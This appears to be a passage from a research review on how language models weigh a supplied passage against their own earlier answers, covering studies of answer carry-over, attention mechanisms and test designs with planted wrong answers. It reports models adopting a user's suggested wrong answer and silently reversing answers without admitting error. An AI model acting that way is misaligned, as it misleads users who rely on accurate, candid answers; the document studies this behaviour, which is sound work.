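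Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time with the document alone and 85.1% of the time after giving its own answer. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 98.4% and 84.0%. An earlier answer made both models less likely to follow the document, but they still followed it in most cases.

The drop of about 14 points may not be due to the earlier answer alone. The words "New source disagrees" appeared only in the second condition and might have prompted the model to compare the two claims. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick also followed the document less often on questions about well-known facts (53.8%) than on questions about obscure ones (84.6%). Training gives a model no knowledge of a private contract or an invented observatory, so a contradicting passage might change its answer about them more easily.

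The documents were also false, so a model that could already name the correct director was right to keep its answer. In document question answering, the user wants to know what the passage says, so keeping an answer that contradicts the passage would be an error.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested the reverse case, in which the earlier answer was wrong and the documents were right. They recorded the wrong answers that four open-weight models gave to hard questions without sources. They then put each answer back in the model's turn, as "The answer is" followed by the wrong name, and supplied up to 3,000 words of passages containing the correct name. For comparison, each model also answered from the same passages, in the same order, without the earlier answer.

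The earlier answer lowered the accuracy of one of the models, Nemotron, by 16.1 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's own wrong answer can override a text it has been given. The observatory conversation isn't an exact match, because these models had answered from memory before they saw any passage, while the observatory model had the text from the start and misread it.

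Pagadala and colleagues also varied how sure the earlier answer sounded and how much the passages helped. The next table covers only replies that committed to a definite answer, and gives the share that repeated the earlier wrong one, pooled over the four models:

| Material supplied after the wrong answer | "My best guess is …, but I'm not sure" | "The answer is …" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 95.2% |
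| On the topic, without the correct answer | 58.6% | 81.8% |
| Relevant evidence, without the correct answer | 29.5% | 53.2% |

The models repeated the wrong answer less often when the passages were more useful, even though none of the passages in this table stated the right answer. They also repeated it less often when they had first stated it tentatively. The figures exclude replies in which a model declined to answer, and the models differed widely in how often they declined. With passages that were merely on topic, Gemma declined 57.8% of the time and Nemotron less than 1%.

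### Users who question the answer

Often the only sign that an answer may be wrong is that the user doubts it. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,100 mathematical word problems, half of which lacked the information needed to solve them. After each answer, the user tried to start a repair by asking "Are you sure?", by asking whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct, or by suggesting another number with "Shouldn't it be 36?" The researchers chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the solvable problems.

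On the solvable problems, the models responded very differently. The ranges cover the three ways of asking:

| Model | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5–0.8% | 71.6–73.1% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 0.3–3.0% | 75.0–82.1% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7–2.0% | 56.9–58.8% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 30.9–43.4% | At most 38% | 62–70% |

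The fifth model, Mistral 7B, was sensitive to wording. It dropped 7.8% of its right answers when the user named the answer in question, but 36.2% when the user asked only "Are you sure?" Claude's figures for wrong answers are based on only about 50 problems because it got so few wrong. The rates of dropped answers may also be somewhat too high, because the program counted any reply without a marked final answer as wrong, even if the model had confirmed its earlier answer.

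GPT-4o changes its answers least, but this alone doesn't make it the most reliable. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, d the share of right answers the model drops and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - a)\,c - a\,d$$

DeepSeek was right on 95% of the solvable problems. Averaged over the three follow-ups, it corrected about 66% of its wrong answers and dropped about 38% of its right ones, which would lower its accuracy by about 33 points, to 62%. (The paper's summary lists a lower final accuracy, 37%.) On the unsolvable problems, where the right response was to say there was no answer, it was right only 18% of the time at first. It corrected about 49% of its wrong answers there and dropped about 23% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose to 54%, while GPT-4o's went from 41% to 40%.

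DeepSeek's readiness to change its answers was harmful when most of them were right and helpful when most were wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time has to correct its wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it drops its right ones to keep its accuracy from falling. GPT-4o's stability preserves many correct answers but gives little help to a user who received a wrong one. A count of how often a model changes its answers doesn't show whether it is correcting wrong ones or dropping right ones, so a test has to report the two rates separately.

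The unsolvable problems resemble questions that a passage doesn't answer. GPT-4o kept 73% to 77% of the answers it had made up for them. Claude reconsidered its answers more often but was also easier to mislead. It gave the suggested 36 as its answer 1,127 times on the 2,600 unsolvable problems, more than any other model.

A user who suggests a wrong answer can also mislead a model that has the right evidence. When Pagadala and colleagues had the user write "I'm certain the answer is …. Please confirm it", with the wrong name filled in, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss, although the supplied passages contained the correct answer. Nemotron's loss was twice as large as when the confident statement was its own. Both the speaker and the wording differed between these two conditions, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

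*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how often models adopted a suggested wrong answer, both when they had already answered and when they hadn't. The two rates for the same question and suggestion had a correlation of 0.49, so something about the question or the suggestion seems to affect whether a model adopts the wrong answer in both cases.

### Four outcomes

A changed or unchanged answer can mean several things to the user. Suppose that a user asks "Who was the last director?" after one of the earlier answers below:

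| Outcome | Earlier answer | New reply |
|---|---|---|
| Silent persistence | Marta Lind | "Marta Lind." |
| Silent reversal | Marta Lind | "Erik Lind." |
| Open correction | Marta Lind | "Erik Lind. I was wrong to name Marta earlier." |
| Unfounded retreat | Erik Lind | "Sorry, it was Marta Lind", or "The text doesn't say." |

When the passage plainly contradicts the earlier answer, the user needs the model to say that the answer was wrong, but most of the experiments can't detect whether it does. Kumaran and colleagues had the model reply with a single letter, and Lachenmaier and colleagues scored only the marked final answer. A silent reversal would therefore count the same as an open correction, as a change of mind in the first study and as a success in the second.

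Laddha and colleagues searched for replies that openly acknowledged a conflict between two instructions. Among replies that followed one of the two, at most 2.92% in any model mentioned the conflict or hedged. This figure may understate how often a chat model would admit to a factual mistake, because the search relied on fixed keywords and many of the replies were tool calls or formatted output, which leave little room for comment.

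A model's explanation may give facts about the subject but reveal little about why the model changed its answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had eight models reason step by step about questions and contradicting documents. In one condition the document came after the model's own answer, and in another the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. He found 71 cases in which a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other. After he removed phrases such as "the document says", the two explanations scored 0.78 for similarity, compared with 0.82 when the model had reached the same answer both times and 0.14 for unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts about a Japanese astronomer in both replies, but accepted the claim that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the other.

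A model can also retreat without good reason by refusing to answer. When the user's insistence kept gpt-oss from answering correctly, the model refused to answer more often than it repeated the wrong name. A test that recorded only accuracy could count those refusals as carry-over.

### How models can be both stubborn and too yielding

Some studies find that models keep their wrong answers when challenged, and others find that they change their answers after almost any objection. Pan and colleagues point out that the two groups of studies use different kinds of conversation. In most studies of excessive agreement, the user gives an opinion and the model has said little. In studies of stubbornness, the model has usually written a long solution and the user replies with a short hint. A model that relied on whichever side had written more would tend to agree with the user in the first setting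 and keep its own answer in the second.

Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in the same model, by comparing its confidence with what the advice justified. If the model's confidence in its answer is p and an adviser with accuracy r names the other option, the confidence should become

$$p' = \frac{(1-r)\,p}{(1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.80 and r = 0.70, the formula gives 0.63, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the formula. A drop that large would take 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Gemma gave only slightly too much weight to advice that agreed with its answer. Unless its confidence in its own answer was above about 0.77, it tended to follow even opposing advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better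 than guessing on a question with two options.

Making the first answer visible counteracted opposing advice by raising Gemma's confidence in that answer. With opposing advice, Gemma was underconfident in its first answer by 0.30 when that answer was hidden, and overconfident by 0.09 when it was visible. The second figure is closer to ideal only because Gemma made two errors that partly cancelled out, giving too much weight to the opposing advice and to its own earlier choice.

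In document question answering, a model's tendency to keep its earlier answer and its tendency to give in to objections often won't offset each other. If the model has wrongly answered "Marta Lind", a user who hasn't read the passage won't object, and the model will probably keep its answer without flagging the error. If the model has correctly answered "Erik Lind" and the user asks "Are you sure?", the model may abandon its answer even though the user has offered no evidence against it. The same model could make both errors in a single conversation.

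## How the passage and the earlier answer compete inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine how it computes its next reply from the conversation. In that computation, the passage and the earlier answer are both earlier text, and they influence the reply through the same operation, *attention*. The experiments below used opinion questions, booking dialogues and mathematics problems, not conversations about a passage, but they help explain how a wrong answer can keep its influence when the right one is in the context.

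### How attention works

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and then updates these vectors in a series of layers. Within each layer, attention is the only step that brings in information from other positions. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines how probable each possible next token is.

Each layer has several attention *heads* that work in parallel. At every position, a head calculates a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors. The query represents the information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value is the information itself. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and takes more of the value where the match is closer. For a single head, and without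 some final adjustments, the formula in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) comes to

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here i is the position that receives information and j is a position that supplies it. The vectors q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the dimension of the query. The weights α are all positive and add up to 1, so a head can give more weight to one position only by giving less to others.

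Suppose that a head at the end of the observatory conversation compares just three earlier tokens. If the exponents in the formula are 1 for "Erik" in the passage, 2 for "Marta" in the earlier answer and 0 for the third token, the weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. These numbers are invented, and a real model has many heads, some of which may give "Erik" more weight than "Marta".

The sum includes every position up to i, so the passage and the earlier answer are both available when the model writes its reply. The formula doesn't reserve any weight for the passage, though a model may learn in training to rely on source texts.

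In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, a complete mathematics problem. They then planted a wrong answer in the model's turn, presented as the result of a "checked calculation", and had the user ask for the final answer. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, although the model could have solved the problem again from the text in its context. The request for "the final answer" may have encouraged it to repeat the planted one.

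### Why later text can't revise earlier text

The sum in the formula also stops at position i, so a token never receives information from later text. The vectors for "Marta Lind" in the model's earlier answer therefore stay the same for the rest of the conversation. If the user writes "That's wrong", the correction only adds new vectors. Even if the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each request, the same opening text produces the same vectors.

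The passage's vectors are fixed in the same way. When the passage comes before the question, its vectors don't depend on the question. A person can reread a page with a new question in mind, but the model can only use the same vectors differently. If the vectors link Erik only weakly to the closing, the link will still be weak at the next question, and re-grounding may repeat the mistake. The model can partly get around this by writing out the relevant sentence before it answers, because the copy comes after the question and gets new vectors that can depend on it.

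### A question about the last director

Suppose the user, after reading "Marta Lind", asks "Who was the last director?" The model begins its reply at the marker that opens its turn. To answer from the passage, it has to connect "last director" with "ran it until it closed in 1950", and then connect that clause with "Erik".

Word order makes this harder. "Erik" comes before the clause about the closing, so the vector at his name can represent that he is Marta's brother but not that he ran the observatory. That information is in the vectors of later words, which can draw on "Erik". The model may therefore need to find the clause first and then the name.

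The earlier answer's position makes it easier to find. "Marta Lind" comes just after the question about who ran the observatory when it closed, so the vectors at her name can already combine the name with that question. A head that matches "last director" to the earlier question could then find the name in one step. The order of the text makes this possible, but it doesn't show how strongly any particular model would favour Marta.

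*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that a model's late attention layers can copy a name from earlier text, but only if they also attend to the words around it. They could copy either "Erik" or "Marta", depending on which name's surrounding words best match the question.

Another kind of head attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined 13 of these heads, and all of them gave more attention to a token when the two tokens before it matched the current text than when only one did, with a difference of about tenfold for some heads. If the user repeats the original question word for word, the text just before the new reply matches the text just before "Marta Lind", so these heads would favour her name. The match is shorter if the user rephrases the question.

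To answer the follow-up "Where had that person trained?", the model must identify "that person" and then find where they trained. It may use different attention heads for this question than for one about dates. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that changing what a question asks about a subject changes which heads take information from the subject's position. A model that correctly returns to the passage for one question may therefore fail to do so for the next.

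### Changing a single word of the earlier answer

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured the influence of an earlier answer by changing one word in it. The experiment used six yes/no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The questions about chess included "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?"

Armstrong asked one question, put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn, and then asked a different question about the same thing. Armstrong used every pair of questions in both orders, which gave 3,600 pairs. In the main version, Armstrong used the system prompt to tell the model to answer as an adult taking a short opinion survey.

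The two versions of each conversation differed by exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that token. Armstrong measured the second answer in *log-odds*, which compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

$$\ell = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

The *coupling* is the difference that the first answer makes to the log-odds of the second:

$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

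Here q₂ is the second question, and the word after each bar is the answer Armstrong planted for the first question. Suppose the model answers "Yes" to the second question with probability 80% after a first "Yes" and 60% after a first "No". The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the coupling is 0.98. The second answer moves in the same direction as the first when the coupling is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

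Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In 21 of them, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model it moved by 71 points.

### The commitment direction

To find out how the first answer has this effect, Armstrong compared the vectors at the answer token in the two versions of a conversation:

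$$d_q(l) = h_l(\text{Yes}; q) - h_l(\text{No}; q)$$

Here h_l is the vector at that token in layer l, and q is the question. Armstrong calls the difference, d_q, the *commitment direction*. The more similar this direction was for two questions, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 in the 22 models. Similar wording doesn't fully explain this, because correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions and of the model's state before answering.

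Armstrong then averaged the directions over questions on all four topics to get one shared direction for each model. To remove it, Armstrong set the part of each vector along this direction to its average value in ordinary text. Armstrong did this at every position, in the layers where information from the first answer moves into later text. For comparison, Armstrong removed a random direction from the same layers in the instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions.

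| Direction removed | Models | Share of the coupling left |
|---|---|---|
| Shared commitment direction | 19 instruction-tuned | −3% to 15% |
| Shared commitment direction | 3 base | −15% to 15% |
| Random direction | 19 instruction-tuned | 75% to 106% |

A negative share means the effect slightly reversed. Armstrong also grouped the pairs by how confident the model was in its second answer when it had seen no earlier one. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model at any confidence level.

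The two conversations differ only in "Yes" and "No", so the effect unsurprisingly depends on how the model represents those words. It is more informative that a single direction works for chess, tomatoes and lawyers. Removing that direction also changed some answers to questions asked on their own, so the direction affects more than consistency with earlier answers. Even with a gentler removal that skipped the first token of the conversation, Qwen3-4B kept only 66% of its yes/no answers to such questions, though 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90%.

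Armstrong also found roughly where in the model the first answer takes effect. Switching the answer token's vector from its "No" state to its "Yes" state in an early layer reproduced the whole coupling. The same change had less effect in later layers, because the tokens after the answer had already used the original vector. The effect began to drop 35% to 65% of the way through the layers in the Qwen models, and 15% to 30% of the way through in the other families.

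In the base models and the three smallest instruction-tuned ones, changing the output of ten attention heads reproduced the whole coupling. In the models with 70 billion or more parameters, the ten most important heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of it. Switching off a few heads is therefore unlikely to stop a large model from using its earlier answers.

### Why one direction can push answers either way

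A first "Yes" often makes a second "Yes" less likely. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. If the model's earlier answer in the observatory example was that Marta was in charge at the closing, the consistent answers are "yes" to "Was the founder still in charge?" and "no" to "Had her brother taken over?"

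Armstrong moved the vector at the first answer a fixed distance along the shared direction and measured how the answer to each second question changed. The same move made "Yes" more likely for some questions and less likely for others. In 19 of the 20 models measured, this change predicted the coupling fairly well. The strength of the shift that the first question and answer had caused along the shared direction predicted it poorly. So whether the second answer moves with the first or against it depends mainly on the second question.

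Logical consistency can't explain all of this, because training also changed how models responded to the same questions. The share of questions with a reversed response rose from 0% in the base version of Mistral-7B to 49% in the instruction-tuned version. It rose from 0% to 14% in Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B, it was 96%.

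In that last model, changing only the system prompt reversed the effect. With the same questions and planted answers, 81% of pairs had a positive coupling when the prompt described a helpful assistant, compared with 12% when it described a survey respondent.

An earlier answer can therefore influence a later one even when the two don't agree. In a conversation about a document, an earlier answer that Marta was the last director could cause a wrong "no" to a later question as easily as a wrong "yes", and neither reply would contain her name.

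The experiment had no source text, and many questions were matters of opinion, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. It also used planted one-word answers and ran the Qwen3 models with their thinking mode off. Unlike "Yes", a name has no single opposite, so removing one direction might not work for an answer like "Marta Lind".

### Values that the user has replaced

In a booking dialogue, a user might ask for a hotel in the north of a city and later change this to the centre. Both values remain in the conversation, and the model has to find the right one. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied how eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters handled such dialogues.

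They used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from the model's vectors. If a probe can tell from a vector that the user asked for the north, then the vector contains that information in a simple form. They tested the probes at several positions on 3,255 values that the user had mentioned three turns before the search:

| Position of the vector | Values identified correctly |
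|---|---|
| Where the user stated the value | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| Just before the model writes its search | 18.2% to 31.3% |
| After the researchers add the name of the field, such as "area" | 61.8% to 94.2% |

The first row is high partly because the word is at that position. The third row shows that the model can often still get the value from the earlier text when it needs it, so the second row doesn't necessarily mean that the model has forgotten the value. Just before the search, other probes could identify fairly well which fields the user had specified. The models seem to keep track of what kinds of information they need and look up most of the details later.

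In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the field name let the probe identify 82% to 98% of values in categories such as price range, but only 3% to 36% of names, times and booking counts. Questions about documents often ask for names and dates, so the model may depend heavily on finding exactly where the passage gives them.

When the user had changed a value, probes could usually identify both the old and new values at the points in the dialogue where the user stated them. Just before the search, the probes could barely tell which value was current, with accuracies of 47.7% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The models themselves sometimes did much better. On pairs of matched dialogues where different values were current, the largest Llama model chose correctly in both dialogues in 72.1% of the pairs. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

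### The influence of an outdated value

Dokme and Heck next tested whether the old value still affected the model's choice. They built 214 pairs of dialogues in which the user gave the same value, v₁, at the same point. In one dialogue v₁ remained current, and in the other the closing message replaced it with v₂. They measured the model's preference as

$$z = \log P(v_1) - \log P(v_2)$$

and then *masked* v₁, meaning that they stopped later text from attending to it. Averaged over the eight models, masking changed z by −14.66 when v₁ was current and by −6.31 when v₂ had replaced it. Masking unrelated text of the same length changed it very little.

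Masking the only mention of a value should reduce support for it in either case, so the important result is the difference between the two figures. The update more than halved the old value's influence but didn't remove it. A change of 6.31 in log-probability multiplies the odds by about 550, but the model may still make the same choice if it already strongly preferred the new value.

The new value's advantage also faded. In the turn where the user made the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, half the models depended about equally on both, and the other half depended more on the old one.

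In some cases the old value clearly caused a mistake. Dokme and Heck reran searches in which two of the models had used an outdated value, this time with that value masked. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Masking other text corrected only 7% to 11%.

### Append, select, deploy

Dokme and Heck summarise their account as "append–select–deploy". New information joins the old without erasing it (append), the model has to select the value that applies (select), and that value has to reach the output (deploy). In the observatory conversation, the passage and the earlier answer are both in the context, and the model has to select Erik over Marta and then give his name in the reply.

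The last step can fail even when the first two succeed. Dokme and Heck examined 687 cases in which the Qwen model had left a requirement out of its search. In 197 of them, measurements suggested that the model had encoded the requirement and did not favour a wrong value. When only the field name was added to the search, the model filled in the right value in 93.4% of these cases. In another 38 cases the model favoured a wrong value, and the same help corrected only 13.2%. Prompting for a fact from the passage may therefore be enough when the model merely omits it, but a model that favours its earlier answer needs a reason to reject that answer.

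Booking dialogues differ from document question answering because the user is the authority on what they want, so the latest statement is normally the right one. In the observatory conversation, the right statement comes first, in the passage, and the wrong answer comes later. A model that had learned to prefer the latest statement would do well at booking hotels but would choose Marta here.

The experiment is closer to the case where the user replaces the passage. A revised text might name Karin Holm as the last director, while the old text still contains Erik's name. By analogy with the booking dialogues, the model might answer "Karin Holm" at first and return to "Erik" a few questions later.

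### Attention to the user's evidence and the model's replies

Lin and colleagues compared how much attention a model gives to the user's information and to its own earlier claims. They used sharded problems, which the user reveals piece by piece. They marked the user's relevant information and the model's *commitments*, by which they mean unsupported guesses and premature answers. For each layer, they calculated

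$$\text{SAAR} = \log \frac{\bar{A}(\text{user evidence}) + \epsilon}{\bar{A}(\text{model's commitments}) + \epsilon}$$

Ā is the average attention each token in the group receives while the model writes its final answer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A higher Self-Anchor Attention Ratio (SAAR) means relatively more attention to the user's information.

For Qwen3-8B the value was 1.45, which means a token of the user's evidence received about four times as much attention as a token of the model's commitments. Despite attending mostly to the right text, the model solved only 65.9% of the mathematics problems given in pieces, compared with 90.2% of those given whole.

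After Lin and colleagues trained the model to answer as it would if it had received the whole problem at once, the ratio rose to 2.49 and accuracy to 82.5%. Two prompting methods gave intermediate values for both. The ratio and accuracy rose together across these four versions, but this doesn't show that the change in attention caused the improvement, and Lin and colleagues call the ratio descriptive, not causal. The ratio also can't show whether attention depends on the text's relevance or on who said it, because all the evidence was in the user's messages.

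Masking the commitments is a more direct test. For 537 problems, Lin and colleagues compared the probability of the correct answer, z*, with that of a wrong answer the model had given earlier, z_self:

$$m = \log p(z^* \mid H) - \log p(z_{\text{self}} \mid H)$$

H is the conversation, and the log-probabilities are adjusted for answer length. In 324 cases, the model gave its earlier wrong answer at least as much probability as the correct one. Masking the commitments raised m by an average of 0.861 in these cases. In the other 213 cases, where the model already preferred the correct answer, m rose by only 0.005.

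The commitments themselves are a more likely explanation for the rise in the low values of m than general disruption from the masking. Lin and colleagues sorted the cases by m before masking, so an edit that just disrupted the model could also have raised the low values. But it should also have lowered the high values, which barely changed, and m rose by about 0.52 on average over all 537 cases. This average doesn't show how often the correct answer overtook the wrong one.

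### Why attention weights don't prove use

An attention head can attend to a word and make the model less likely to output it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reproduced an experiment in which the context contains a false statement that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Some heads attended strongly to the false word but lowered its probability, which helped the model give the true answer. In the observatory conversation, strong attention to "Marta Lind" could therefore help lower the probability of that answer.

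The attention weight also doesn't show how much information a head takes from a position. The output depends on the weight multiplied by the value, so a large weight on a small value may add little. Many models give most of their attention to the first token of the input, as Armstrong notes, even though the answer rarely comes from that token.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that averaging attention over heads is an unreliable way to estimate which text influenced a reply. Researchers can measure influence directly by removing text and observing what changes, but this takes a lot of computation. Their method uses some of these removals to learn how much weight to give each head's attention, and its estimates are about as good as those of methods that need many removals.

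In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention in tasks such as navigating a maze. As the context grew, the models gave a larger share of their attention to their own earlier replies, while the share for user messages stayed about the same and the share for the system prompt fell. Each new token attended especially to tokens at about the same point in earlier replies, a pattern that Wan and colleagues associate with imitation. But they averaged attention over all heads in the last layer, so again, these figures alone don't show that the replies caused the imitation.

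In those tasks, the user sent a new message every turn. A passage usually appears only once, at the start, so its share of attention may fall as the model's answers accumulate, like the system prompt's.

### When the passage is long

A long document puts more text between a question and the sentence that answers it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* tested models on questions that described an item without using any of its content words, with three similar items as distractors. The models answered at least 90% of these questions when the item was about 1,000 tokens back, but almost none when it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back.

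The question "Who was the last director?" shares no content words with "ran it until it closed in 1950". That shouldn't matter in a two-sentence passage. But in a hundred-page report, the sentence about Erik could be tens of thousands of tokens away, while "Marta Lind" is in the previous turn, just after a question with nearly the same meaning. The strongest current models may handle such distances much better than the models in this test, but the earlier answer would still be easier to find.

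The order of facts may matter too. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that models locate facts in their context partly by order of mention, using a separate internal "address" for each fact. The addresses of later facts lie closer together, which could make facts near the end of a long passage harder to tell apart. The model's own answers come after the passage, but they might not have addresses of this kind.

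The passage in document question answering is complete from the start, unlike survey answers, a user's changing wishes or problems revealed in pieces. A closer test would use a conversation like the one about the observatory and mask first the sentence about Erik, then the earlier answer "Marta Lind". Comparing how the reply changes in each case would show how much each source contributed.

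## Tests that tell re-reading from repeating

When a model wrongly names Marta Lind as the last director twice, it may have misread the passage the same way both times, so the repeat doesn't prove that it relied on its earlier answer. Suppose the model names Lind in six of ten attempts when it sees only the passage and the question, and in eight of ten when it also sees its earlier answer. The earlier answer then accounts for about two of the eight repeats. The other six come from misreading the passage, which would happen even if the model hadn't seen its earlier answer.

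Testing therefore requires asking the model the same question after several versions of the conversation that differ as little as possible, and comparing the replies.

### Five versions of one conversation

In the simplest version, the model receives only the passage and the question "Who was the last director?", with no history. Its replies show how well it reads this passage and how often it makes the mistake that the experimenter will later plant.

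A conversation also differs from a single question in being longer and containing an earlier question, and either difference could affect the model's reply, whatever its earlier answer was. To control for this, the experimenter keeps the user's earlier question but replaces the model's answer with a neutral reply.

In the next version, the model's turn contains the correct answer, "Erik Lind", as in the gold histories of CoQA and QuAC. If accuracy is higher than with the neutral reply, the earlier answer helped. It may have made the question clearer, or the model may have copied it.

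The version with the planted answer "Marta Lind" differs from the neutral one only in the earlier reply, so if more of the new replies name Marta than in the neutral version, the planted answer caused the increase.

The last version keeps the history the same and changes the passage. Suppose the revised passage names Karin Holm as the last director, while the earlier answer is still "Erik Lind". If the model now replies "Karin Holm", it must have taken her name from the passage, because the name appears nowhere else in the input. Only this version can provide such direct evidence of re-reading.

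A model might also simply prefer one of the two names. Combining both passages with both earlier answers guards against this:

| | Earlier answer: Erik | Earlier answer: Karin |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage (Erik was last) | Erik either way | Erik if the model re-reads, Karin if it repeats |
| Edited passage (Karin was last) | Karin if the model re-reads, Erik if it repeats | Karin either way |

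Two measures summarise the effect of a planted wrong answer, w:

$$\text{net carry-over} = P(w \mid \text{planted}) - P(w \mid \text{no history})$$

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{neutral}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{planted})$$

Both measure how much the earlier answer changes the replies, but neither can distinguish a model that repeats its earlier answer without using the passage from one that uses the passage and still gives that answer. Only repeating without using the passage is carry-over in the strict sense, so "net carry-over" may include some cases where the model did use it.

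### An example with 200 questions

The following numbers are invented. An experimenter puts 200 questions to a model in four of the five versions and counts the replies:

| Version | Right | Gives the planted answer | Other wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 180 | 6 | 14 |
| Neutral reply | 176 | 6 | 18 |
| Correct earlier answer | 190 | 10 wrong replies in all | |
| Planted wrong answer | 130 | 58 | 12 |

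With the wrong answer planted in its history, the model repeats it on 58 of 200 questions (29%). Without any history, it gives the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so net carry-over is 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 33.

Accuracy falls 23 points, from 88% with the neutral reply to 65% with the planted answer. This loss is smaller than the net carry-over because the planted answer also replaced some other mistakes. Compared with the neutral reply condition, 52 more replies give the planted answer, 46 fewer are right, and 6 fewer contain other errors.

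If a test used only conversations whose earlier answers were correct, the model would score 95%, and it would seem to do better in conversation than on single questions, where it scores 90%. But the follow-up questions here rephrase earlier ones, so a model that copied every earlier answer without reading the passage would score 100% on that test, and zero if the earlier answers were replaced with wrong ones.

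The experimenter also can't tell from the counts which of the 58 repeats the planted answer caused. Running each question several times in every version would give a rate for each question and show how much replies vary when nothing has changed. If the experimenter keeps only the questions that the model gets right without a history, those questions should come from a separate run, so that lucky guesses don't exaggerate the later drop in accuracy.

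### Building the test from CoQA or QuAC

Both datasets mark the evidence for their answers, so an experimenter knows which sentence to edit. Questions with a name, date, place or number as the answer work best. Yes/no questions work less well because a guessing model would give the planted answer about half the time.

The planted wrong answer can be someone else in the passage, as Marta is. This resembles a real mistake, but the model could also make that mistake itself by misreading the passage, so the no-history version is essential. A name that appears nowhere in the passage almost rules out misreading as the source of a repeat, but it is easier to reject and resembles an invented fact more than a reading mistake. An experimenter could use both kinds and report them separately. QuAC's unanswerable questions allow a further test, in which the planted answer supplies information missing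 from the passage and the right reply is still "cannot answer".

The dataset's next question is often unsuitable, since nearly a quarter of the prewritten questions stopped making sense once ExCorD's answers replaced the human ones. The experimenter should write a follow-up that means the same thing in every version, such as "Who was the last director?", and check it by giving the passage and the question to people who haven't seen the conversation.

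Edits to the passage have to be consistent. If Karin replaces Erik in one sentence but a later sentence still has "her brother" in charge at the closing, the passage contradicts itself. QuAC's texts come from Wikipedia, so a model may also remember the original from training and answer with the old name without taking it from the conversation. Running the model on the edited passage without the conversation history shows how often this happens.

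### Scoring the replies

F1 is a poor measure here because it can give half marks for the wrong person. Searching for the planted name is also unreliable, since it would count "It was Erik Lind, and I was wrong to name Marta Lind" as a repeat when it is a correction. The scorer should instead record which person, date or number the reply gives as its answer.

The three kinds of commitment need different follow-ups. For an asserted fact, the reply either repeats it or gives the passage's version. A calculation question can test the same fact without using the name, provided that the earlier answer and the passage lead to different numbers, as they do for the last director (16 and 29 years).

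When the test concerns a referent, the follow-up question should have a different answer for each person the referent could be. After the model answers "Marta Lind", the user might ask "In what year did that person take over?" A reply of "1921" means the model still treats Marta as the last director, "1934" alone is a silent reversal, and "1934" with an explanation is an open correction. The follow-up makes no sense without the earlier conversation, so the only usable control is the neutral reply, where the earlier question about who ran the observatory when it closed still identifies the person.

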